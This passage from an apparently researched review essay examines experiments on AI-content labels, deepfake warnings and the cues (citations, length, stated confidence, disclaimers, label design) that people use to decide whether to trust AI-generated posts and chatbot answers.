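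- Belief about origin: whether AI made the clip.
- Belief in the claim: whether a dam burst.
- Attitude towards the subject: what the viewer thinks of the company that owns the dam.
- Conduct: whether the viewer shares the clip, complains to the company or leaves the house.

A label may affect whether people think AI made a video, whether they believe its story, how they feel about the company it shows, and whether they share it. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a label may convince someone that AI made a video of a company's dam bursting, but if the water authority has also reported the flood, they have no reason to stop believing that the dam burst. Someone who decides that the story is invented may still feel uneasy about the company after watching the video. And someone who believes the story may not share it, because their friends make fun of people who post AI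 videos.

Some experiments described earlier found such gaps. In Wang and colleagues' British study, a label made an article about basic income seem less accurate but had no detectable effect on support for the policy. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, plain AI labels lowered belief in a post but barely changed people's intention to share it.

### Labels on persuasive text

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes directly by asking 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, showing them a message in favour of it and asking again. The policies concerned geoengineering, imported drugs, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views so that the messages would have a good chance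 of persuading participants.

Gallegos and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one message for each policy, using evidence and expert endorsements, then corrected any factual errors by hand. In July 2024, everyone assigned to a policy read the same message. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" trained in US policy had generated it, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

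Support rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw either label, 92% believed it (94.6% for the AI label alone), but the labels did not significantly affect how much people's views changed.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |
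| AI label against human label, among people who believed the label | −1.82 | −3.74 to +0.10 |

The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Of the five personal characteristics examined, only age mattered. Older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

The first row, which compares the AI label with no label, is the most relevant to policy because, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, human-written text would carry no label under most proposals. Its range includes a reduction of up to 1.73 of the 9.74 points, or about 18% of the persuasive effect, so the study rules out a large reduction but not a modest one. A modest reduction would also be hard to detect in this comparison because 31% of the people who saw no label already thought that AI had written the message.

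The word "expert" may have made the messages with the AI label more persuasive. Platforms' labels don't call the AI an expert, and in the earlier headline experiments, a plain label made the text seem slightly less accurate. The study didn't test a plain AI label. It also had no group that read nothing, so some of the 9.74 points may come from people who guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. That wouldn't bias the comparison between labels, but it would mean the messages were less persuasive than they seem.

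### Was it a mistake to be persuaded?

Gallegos and colleagues conclude that labels alone are a weak response to AI-generated persuasion. That conclusion is fair if labels are meant to make AI text less persuasive. Whether it also holds for calibrating trust depends on how good the arguments were.

An argument for importing cheaper drugs is equally strong whether a person or a machine writes it, provided that its evidence is real and relevant. The researchers had removed the factual errors, so readers who were equally persuaded with and without the label may have responded correctly. A label that halved the arguments' persuasive effect would have led readers to undervalue sound arguments.

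But the readers didn't know about the corrections. Language models sometimes invent facts and sources, so someone who can't check a message has some reason to discount it when they learn that AI wrote it. The messages were also one-sided, although most human advocacy is too.

We would expect messages to be equally persuasive whatever their label if readers judge arguments on their merits, but also if readers pay no attention to authorship or quality. An experiment could distinguish these two kinds of reader by using a sound and an unsound version of each message. If a label makes people read more critically, it should make the unsound version less persuasive without affecting the sound one.

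Labels can also reduce the influence of text that should be influential. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on AI and health information, describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. In another study in the review, by Ballot and colleagues, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, but it fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. If the corrections were right, knowing that they came from AI left people more misinformed.

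A text's origin matters more when it relies on personal experience. "I lost my house when the dam burst" is evidence only if a real person lost a house, so a reader who learns that AI invented the speaker should give the story almost no weight. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more for personal, human-sounding appeals than for the factual style they tested. That would be sensible, but their experiment included no such appeals.

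### Confessions that viewers knew were fake

A fabricated confession is not evidence of guilt, so people who know it is fake should ignore it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether they do.

The first two experiments used a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. The deepfake put another actor's face on the man in the original recording. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat.

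Before watching the video, some participants read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. Afterwards, they rated whether the person was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint was "impossible to say", which is the right answer for someone with no evidence.

In the first experiment, people who had read the warning still leaned towards guilt (0.87), while people who saw the control version leaned slightly towards innocence (−0.40). The second experiment added groups with no warning, groups with a general warning that deepfakes exist, and groups that watched the original recording instead of the deepfake.

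| Warning before the video | Deepfake: guilty? | Deepfake: fake? | Original: guilty? | Original: fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| General | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The control group's guilt rating was −0.29. Compared with that, the deepfake raised guilt ratings by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with the specific warning. By this rough measure, the warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence, which is a substantial reduction, but more than a third remained.

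The warnings also had different effects on whether people thought the deepfake was fake and whether they believed its claim. The general warning lowered guilt ratings a lot without making people any more likely to call the deepfake fake. The specific warning made people much surer that it was fake, but lowered guilt ratings hardly more than the general warning did. Each group had only 34 to 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two warnings.

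The specific warning also made people less sure of Carter's guilt when they watched the original recording, so a mistaken warning could make people doubt real evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because they can make people cynical about all video.

### Did they really know?

About half of the participants who accepted a warning that the video was a deepfake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who had read the warning accepted that the video was fake, and 54% of those 52 still used it to reach that conclusion. The share was 45% in the second experiment, which counted people who had seen either warning, and 50% in the third. In the control groups, about one person in ten concluded from the video that Carter was guilty.

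Clark and Lewandowsky describe these people as knowing that the video was fake, which may be too strong. Their coding grouped "maybe yes" with "probably yes" and "definitely yes", so some of these people may have been quite unsure. A person who thinks the confession is only possibly fake still has some evidence of guilt.

The fictional setting is another problem, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants judged an invented man from an invented video of him. Some may have answered as they would about a film, where it makes sense to call a character guilty even though an actor played him. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but people don't always explain how they understood a question.

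Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Those who were warned read that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake, so what it showed was "likely to be false". This warning goes further than an AI label because it also casts doubt on the witness's claim. It lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but people who had read it still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

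Some of that remaining influence could be reasonable, because the warning said only that the content was "likely" to be false. Suppose a viewer would give the politician a 5% chance of being guilty without the video and an 80% chance if a real witness had accused him. If the warning leaves the viewer 80% sure that the video is fake, the estimate should be

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%

This estimate is four times that of someone who never saw the video, and it involves no mistake. A better test would ask participants for the percentage chance that the video is fake, then check whether they believe the accusation more than that answer justifies. Until then, the experiments are good evidence that a video still has some influence on people who have been warned about it, but weaker evidence of how much of that influence is irrational.

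### The continued influence effect

Psychologists have known for decades that false information can keep affecting people's reasoning after a clear and credible correction. They call this the continued influence effect. Clark and Lewandowsky cite related research on jurors, whose verdicts can reflect inadmissible evidence even after a judge tells them to disregard it.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event, whose parts help explain one another. A correction removes one part and may not replace it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that this happened in the hit-and-run experiments. Somebody had injured the victim, and the deepfake provided the only suspect. Because an unexplained event is uncomfortable, people may have kept the accusation as the best available answer.

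This explanation fits the bribery video less well. Participants had not read about a missing sum of money or a suspicious planning decision, so they had no unexplained event that the confession could account for. They also saw the warning before the video, when there was nothing yet to remove from their mental model.

Another explanation is that people give up information more readily if they distrust its source and trust the correction. In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a voiceover introduced the supposed witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered guilt ratings, but the deepfake warning had a larger effect when she seemed respectable, perhaps because there was more influence left to remove. Together, the warning and the attack on her character removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

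People may also rely more on what they see in a video than on the warning. In all three of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, participants who decided that the deepfake was fake more often cited something in the video, such as a visual flaw, than the warning. If flaws convince people more than warnings do, warnings may become somewhat less effective as deepfakes improve.

If unexplained events are part of the problem, an AI label on the dam clip is a poor remedy because it doesn't explain what happened. A warning could provide that explanation by saying, "The street flooded because a water main broke, and someone used AI to add the dam." Spearing and colleagues propose testing warnings that explain why someone made the deepfake or how others detected it. But somebody would have to investigate the event before writing a warning that explains what happened, as with a veracity warning.

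### Damage to reputations

People's attitudes can also change when they find a video hard to believe. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, people who had read the warning judged Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did. Their average unsuitability rating was 1.45, compared with 0.13 in the control group.

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) studied deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, more than 3,000 adults in the US and the Netherlands took part in 2021. American participants saw either a genuine speech by Nancy Pelosi or a deepfake in which she sympathised with the people who had stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants saw either a genuine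 speech by Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, or a deepfake in which he attacked immigrants.

People found the deepfakes of politicians much less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check shown after the video made the video even less believable but did not repair the politician's reputation. Advice on spotting fabricated news had almost no effect.

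A minority of viewers who believed the video could have caused the whole drop in the politician's average ratings. But then the fact-check should have improved the ratings, since it lowered belief, and it didn't. That makes it more likely that some of the damage came from seeing the politician say those words, whether or not viewers thought they were genuine. Americans who saw the deepfake twice thought even less of Pelosi but found the video no more believable, which also suggests that the damage did not depend only on belief.

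Fact-checks may not always fail in this way. Spearing and colleagues note that in other research, corrections have often eliminated the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of the accused. The damage to Pelosi and Buma had also largely faded by the end of the week, and watching the deepfake did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot. Damage that lasts for days would matter more if the deepfake appeared two days before an election than at most other times in a politician's career.

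The fact-checks refuted the politicians' supposed statements point by point. An AI label contains much less information, so there is little reason to expect it to protect a reputation better.

### Likes and the bond with creators

The intentions people report in surveys are a weak guide to what they do in their own feeds. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing stated intentions. Although these studies compared communicators rather than labelled and unlabelled copies of one post, they suggest that a drop in intentions may not appear in behaviour.

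The best field evidence comes from TikTok. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) found that engagement with posts fell after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. The study covered more than a million posts, according to The Daily Carnage's *Made With AI?* (2026).

Other things may have changed at the same time, such as how TikTok ranked disclosed posts or what creators chose to make with AI. Carney and colleagues therefore also ran eight experiments and found that disclosure itself reduces engagement. People engaged less because they felt less of a parasocial connection, the one-sided emotional bond a viewer can form with a creator, and not because they doubted the content's quality or disliked AI in general. The connection was weaker partly because they thought the creator had made less effort, and disclosures that signalled more effort reduced the loss.

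So people can change their behavior for reasons unrelated to whether a claim is true. A viewer who likes the dam clip less because its creator seems lazy has not become better at judging whether a flood report is true. An accurate AI-illustrated report about the same dam could lose as many likes as the invented story. A notice that stressed how much work went into a clip could win back some of those likes, but it could do the same for a carefully made forgery.

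Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) also found lower engagement in two online experiments, described in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, in which 325 and 371 people viewed Instagram profiles. Engagement fell most for emotional content. Wessel says in a Copenhagen Business School account of the research that the content was identical and that the decline was much smaller for posts labelled as AI-enhanced than for posts labelled as AI-generated. The comparison posts had a label saying that a human had created them, which ordinary human posts don't have. If that label makes a post more appealing, the experiments overstate how much an AI label lowers engagement.

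Even a small loss of likes gives honest creators a reason not to disclose that they used AI, so labels that rely on creators' disclosures could become rarer.

### How much influence labels can remove

The fifth premise is partly right. Specific warnings reduce a deepfake's influence but don't eliminate it, and a label can change how people behave without improving their judgement.

The reduction across a whole platform would be smaller than in the experiments. In the September 2026 upload test, platforms labelled 61% of AI-made posts. If half of viewers noticed the label, as in the earlier made-up example, and it removed 63% of a deepfake's influence from those who did, the total reduction would be

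0.61 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 19%

Labels on social media probably help even less than the warnings Clark and Lewandowsky tested. Their participants read a warning and an explanation before the video began, whereas a viewer on Instagram may see only "AI info" above a clip that is already playing.

Clark and Lewandowsky argue that governments and platforms should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them. Their results support this most strongly for videos that show a real person making a false confession, because that person suffers any harm the label fails to prevent. The case is much weaker for AI-written arguments about drug imports, because readers who are persuaded by them may not be mistaken. Removal also makes a platform's errors more harmful, because viewers still have some chance to judge a real confession for themselves if it is wrongly labelled, but not if the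 platform deletes it.

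## How people decide whether to rely on an AI assistant's answer

Someone who asks a chatbot whether the dam above their town has burst already knows that AI will write the answer, so an "AI-generated" label would tell them nothing new and wouldn't help them decide whether to leave the house. If they saw the news on social media, they could look at who posted it and how many people liked it. A chatbot has the same name and design whether its answer is right or wrong, so people have to judge the answer by whether it has links, how long it is, how sure it sounds and what reasons it gives.

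An AI label is more useful when people get an AI answer without asking for one. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 Google searches in seven countries. An AI-written answer appeared for 42% of the searches made from the US and for about half of all health queries. In a separate experiment, they showed people the same text as either an AI answer or an ordinary search result. The AI version scored 0.04 points lower on a seven-point trust scale, and people were less willing to share it, by 0.14 points. The sharing result held up in the robustness checks, but the trust result was the only main result whose statistical significance changed in one of them.

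A cue may help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or it may only make them accept more of both. Some of the experiments measured only trust, while others recorded whether people adopted the answer.

### Source links

In a chatbot's answer, links to sources are the closest equivalent to an expert's name. Li and Aral ran an experiment with 4,927 Americans, using answers that Google's AI search gave in January 2024 to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Adding links to the answers raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12.

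In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken one or with a working link to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower than in answers whose links were all valid, a difference that could be due to chance. People evidently responded to the presence of links, whether or not they were all valid. But each of these answers had only one bad link, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links were all fake.

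When asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI mistakenly included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising public spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links raised trust in this answer too, although the article's title could have exposed the mistake.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from March 2024 in which 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own on a website that used GPT-4. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant web pages or pages taken at random from other participants' questions.

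Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their main regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which is probably too little to distinguish from chance.

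The gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations is also odd. Participants saw only a number in brackets and had to hover over it to see the web address, which they did for just 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, but trust in checked answers would have had to fall by almost three points for noticing bad citations to explain the whole gap. The gap may instead reflect differences between the people in each group, since the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people.

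People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but this may have been because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it. After people checked a random citation, their trust in later answers did not noticeably fall.

Few people check the sources that chatbots cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users of every one hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's users checked most often, with about 22% hovering and 12% clicking. Satisfaction was high even for chatbots whose references were less accurate.

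A human writer who invents sources risks being caught, so readers can reasonably treat a reference as some evidence of honest work even without looking it up. A language model can produce an invented reference as easily as a real one, so its unchecked references are weaker evidence. *GhostCite* (2026) found that models often fabricate references and were poor at spotting fabricated ones. Thirteen models judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and were right 38% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but opening the link is a safer check than asking another chatbot about it.

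### Length and fluency

A longer answer can make an AI assistant seem more knowledgeable. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this impression is correct. In the first experiment, 122 people were shown answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

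The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. Chatbots don't normally show users these probabilities. The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

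| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but little of it reached people through the text.

People also overestimated the models in general. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by how confident people were in them and compares each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

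ECE = Σ (share of answers in band) × |average confidence − share right|

For GPT-3.5, people's confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average. This error was almost the same whether or not they thought they knew the topic well.

The size of this error depends on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is nearly always right would look overconfident on these questions. Today's models are much more accurate, so people may overestimate them less. But greater accuracy doesn't make the remaining wrong answers easier to recognise.

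The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones, and nine for answers that gave no reasons. People were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling which were right, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without any.

The length of a person's answer may be a rough sign of how much they know, because someone who knows little about dams soon runs out of things to say about them. Length is less informative when the answer comes from a language model, which can write 115 words about anything.

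The same problem applies to fluency, though none of these experiments varied it separately. A person who hesitates or writes confusingly about a subject may not understand it. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so fluency can't help readers tell which answers are correct.

### Stated confidence

The second experiment also varied whether the model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer. People's confidence in the answer closely followed this wording. The researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, so it could not help people judge which answers were right and could only mislead them.

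Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better. People responded to the wording as before, but it was now a better guide to whether an answer was right. An AI label helps in a similar way in a feed where AI posts are false more often than other posts.

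However, honest wording did not help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it. Outside an experiment, someone who reads "I am not sure whether the dam has burst" can phone the water authority, so the warning could be more useful than these results suggest.

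Li and Aral tested colour instead of words, highlighting statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if there was conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and Li and Aral conclude that people trust an answer less when they see how certain it is, even if it is highly certain.

A simpler explanation that fits their figures is that people read orange as a warning and green as reassurance, which is what the colours meant. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange, they account for nearly all of the average drop, and the two-colour version barely lowered trust. The study didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the colours made people doubt wrong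 answers more than right ones.

In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their own decisions also rose with the AI's certainty, from an average of about 5.6 out of 7 when its certainty was low to 5.9 when it was high. It made no detectable difference to their confidence whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation.

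### Explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The sources were all real and mostly accurate.

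The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is d′, calculated here from the other two columns by counting agreement with a right answer as a hit and agreement with a wrong answer as a false alarm.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
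| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The values could therefore be negative even if people judged the answers sensibly.

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, making them the only cue so far that clearly improved reliance rather than just increasing it.

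People relied on wrong answers least when they saw sources alone, but adding an explanation helped them accept right answers, so this result doesn't mean assistants should give links without explanations. If people behaved as they do in the table, sources alone would lead to the highest share of correct decisions only if the assistant were wrong more than about 43% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people would decide correctly about 77% of the time with sources and an explanation, and 71% with sources alone.

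Explanations may have a drawback, because they make people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. People said they would follow up on 65% of Theta's wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation or sources, and on 28% when they came with an explanation. Asking a follow-up question is one of the few checks that are easier with a chatbot than with a news article.

Links to sources seem to help mostly because some people open them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. People chose whether to click, so more careful people may have clicked more. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked.

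This also explains why Kim and colleagues seem to disagree with Li and Aral. Theta's readers could use real sources to correct a wrong answer. Readers can't check an answer against a broken link, but the link can still make the answer look well researched to someone who doesn't open it.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction was good evidence of a mistake. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those with consistent explanations.

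The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions may have made people doubt the answers. Even so, 70% of people accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, although the arithmetic took only a moment. Contradictions may help people judge when to doubt an answer, but only if they read closely enough to notice them.

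### Standing disclaimers

Chatbots often carry a permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Because the notice appears with every answer, it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. It can correct someone who thinks chatbots never make mistakes, but for everyone else it can at most lower trust in general. If an assistant is usually right, this will make people reject more good answers than bad ones.

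It is unclear whether notices about AI's limitations lower trust. In Li and Aral's experiment, one group read an introduction to Google's AI search that listed its strengths and its limitations, including misinterpretation and bias, but the introduction had no detectable effect on average. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated AI, financial and medical content that came with disclaimers. They trusted the AI content least, but still rated it above the middle of the scale, and said the disclaimers influenced them about equally in all three areas. These ratings can't show how much people would have trusted the content without a disclaimer. Some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

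That reaction would make sense with a person. An engineer who says "I'm not certain about this dam" has chosen to say it about this dam, which suggests that they will speak up when they have doubts. A notice on every answer gives no such sign, because nobody chose to put it on that answer in particular. A 2026 randomised trial in *Medical Education*, cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found, in the words of its title, that "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

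One experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), found a disclaimer that worked. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two photographs of jars. They gave their own answers first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the plain advice. For others, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, had uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, or left out the final answer so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

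The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The ratio is the second column divided by the third, so a higher ratio means people were more selective about the advice they followed.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
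| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and withholding the answer mainly made people follow less advice of either kind. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and no version significantly improved it for the jars.

A notice could help people tell right advice from wrong by prompting them to examine it, even if the notice is the same on every answer. This would fit the difference between the tasks, since a reader can find a flaw in a logical argument but has little way to check an estimate of hidden beans.

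There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The disclaimer affected how long people spent on the advice less than either of the other changes did, so there is little sign that they examined the advice much more carefully. The result depends on just two logic questions. The researchers tested the ratio 12 times, counting three ways of defining reliance for the jars, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be luck. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see all the time, and their participants saw it only a few times.

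People's own confidence was not a reliable cue for whether to follow the AI's advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow it than after a right one.

### Notices about a particular model

A notice could be more useful if it differed between assistants. Suppose two assistants each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 30, the first responds "I don't know" to 27 and guesses wrongly on three, while the second responds "I don't know" to 12 and guesses wrongly on 18.

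| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 18 |
| "I don't know" | 27 | 12 |
| Chance that an answer is wrong | 4% | 20% |

In this invented example, both assistants get 70% of the questions right, but an answer from the second is five times as likely to be wrong as an answer from the first. The notice "AI can make mistakes" would be true of both and leaves out this difference. A notice saying "about one in five answers to questions like this is wrong" would give people a reason to treat the two differently. The display experiment in Lee and See's review showed that people can use information about reliability.

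The notice would still help people choose between assistants, but not decide which of one assistant's answers to trust. Someone who uses only the second assistant would see the same notice on every answer, though it would be more informative than a general disclaimer. The figure would also have to match the kind of question, since an assistant that is rarely wrong about history may often be wrong about local news, and it would need updating with every new model. To tell which of the second assistant's 88 answers to doubt, people need a cue that varies from answer to answer, such as wording that honestly reflects the assistant's confidence.

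### Which shortcuts carry over from human sources

People judge AI answers using most of the shortcuts they use to judge other information. They trust an answer more when it cites sources, is longer or sounds confident, as they might with a person. Other users' opinions also affect their trust. Li and Aral showed some participants a randomly chosen percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. Answers shown with a figure between 5% and 35% scored 0.21 points lower on trust than answers shown with a figure between 65% and 95%.

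The reason these shortcuts work for human writing doesn't apply to AI answers. A person usually needs some knowledge to write a long explanation with references, but a language model can produce one even when its answer is wrong. Sources are still useful if they are real and people open them, and stated confidence would be useful if it matched the model's internal confidence. Length and fluency are little help in judging whether an answer is right.

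It is harder to find a mental shortcut that has the opposite of its usual effect. The best candidate is the machine heuristic, which would normally lead people to trust AI more, because people in Li and Aral's experiment trusted the AI version slightly less. But the experiment compared it with results from a search engine, which is also a machine. Disclaimers can backfire when people take them as a sign of honesty, but then people are applying an ordinary human shortcut to a notice that doesn't warrant it.

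Chatbots offer a few cues that people can't easily get from a doctor. Software can highlight the words a chatbot was least sure of, and users can ask it the same question several times. Kim and colleagues note that language models often change their answer when asked again or challenged, and participants in an earlier part of their study took such changes as a sign of unreliability. That seems sensible, since at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

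## Label designs and defaults meant to make people check

A plain AI label leaves viewers to guess how often AI posts are false, and there is little sign that it makes them check. A better design could give people information that differs between reliable and unreliable posts, or get them to examine a post or look for another source. Many experiments on label design instead measured whether people noticed, liked or trusted the label, all of which can improve without people getting better at judging posts.

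### Wording and position

In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* (2023), Epstein and colleagues tested nine terms on thousands of people in the US, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. People took terms such as "AI-generated" to mean that AI had made the content. According to MIT Sloan, they associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" most with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. But they took "AI manipulated" mainly as a statement about AI's involvement, so adding "AI" to "manipulated" seems to change what people think the label means.

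The study tested what people thought the terms meant, not whether the terms improved their judgement. "Manipulated" would help someone judge the dam clip only if platforms applied it to misleading clips and not to harmless ones.

*Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) describes how Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on photographs in 2024 after small edits, such as extending a background. Users complained that this was unfair, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new wording is less accusatory, but viewers still can't tell from it whether an edit matters.

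*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs that differed in tone, colour, position and detail. In August 2024, 911 people looked at eight images, four real and four made or edited with AI. All ten designs made people more likely to think the images came from AI. The words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image had the largest effect, with an average rating of 3.5 out of 5, and the same words with an icon at the top averaged 3.46. Differences between the designs explained only about 0.6% of the variation in people's answers.

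But each group saw its label on all eight images, including the four real ones, so anyone who believed the label was misled half the time. This was also true of the most trusted design, a longer description modelled on Content Credentials. The main results combine real and AI images, so the study can show which labels people believe, but not which ones help them tell real images from AI ones.

None of the label designs changed how willing people said they were to like, comment on or share the images. Participants mildly agreed that the labels made them think before engaging, but that is only their own impression.

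### Covering the whole post

In *Human or AI?*, a study for the Canadian think tank the Dais, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) tested a much more noticeable label. They surveyed 2,472 people, using a browser extension to rebuild each participant's Facebook feed with two AI-generated posts added. Some participants saw the posts without a label, some saw a small label at the top, and some had to dismiss a full-screen notice before seeing each post.

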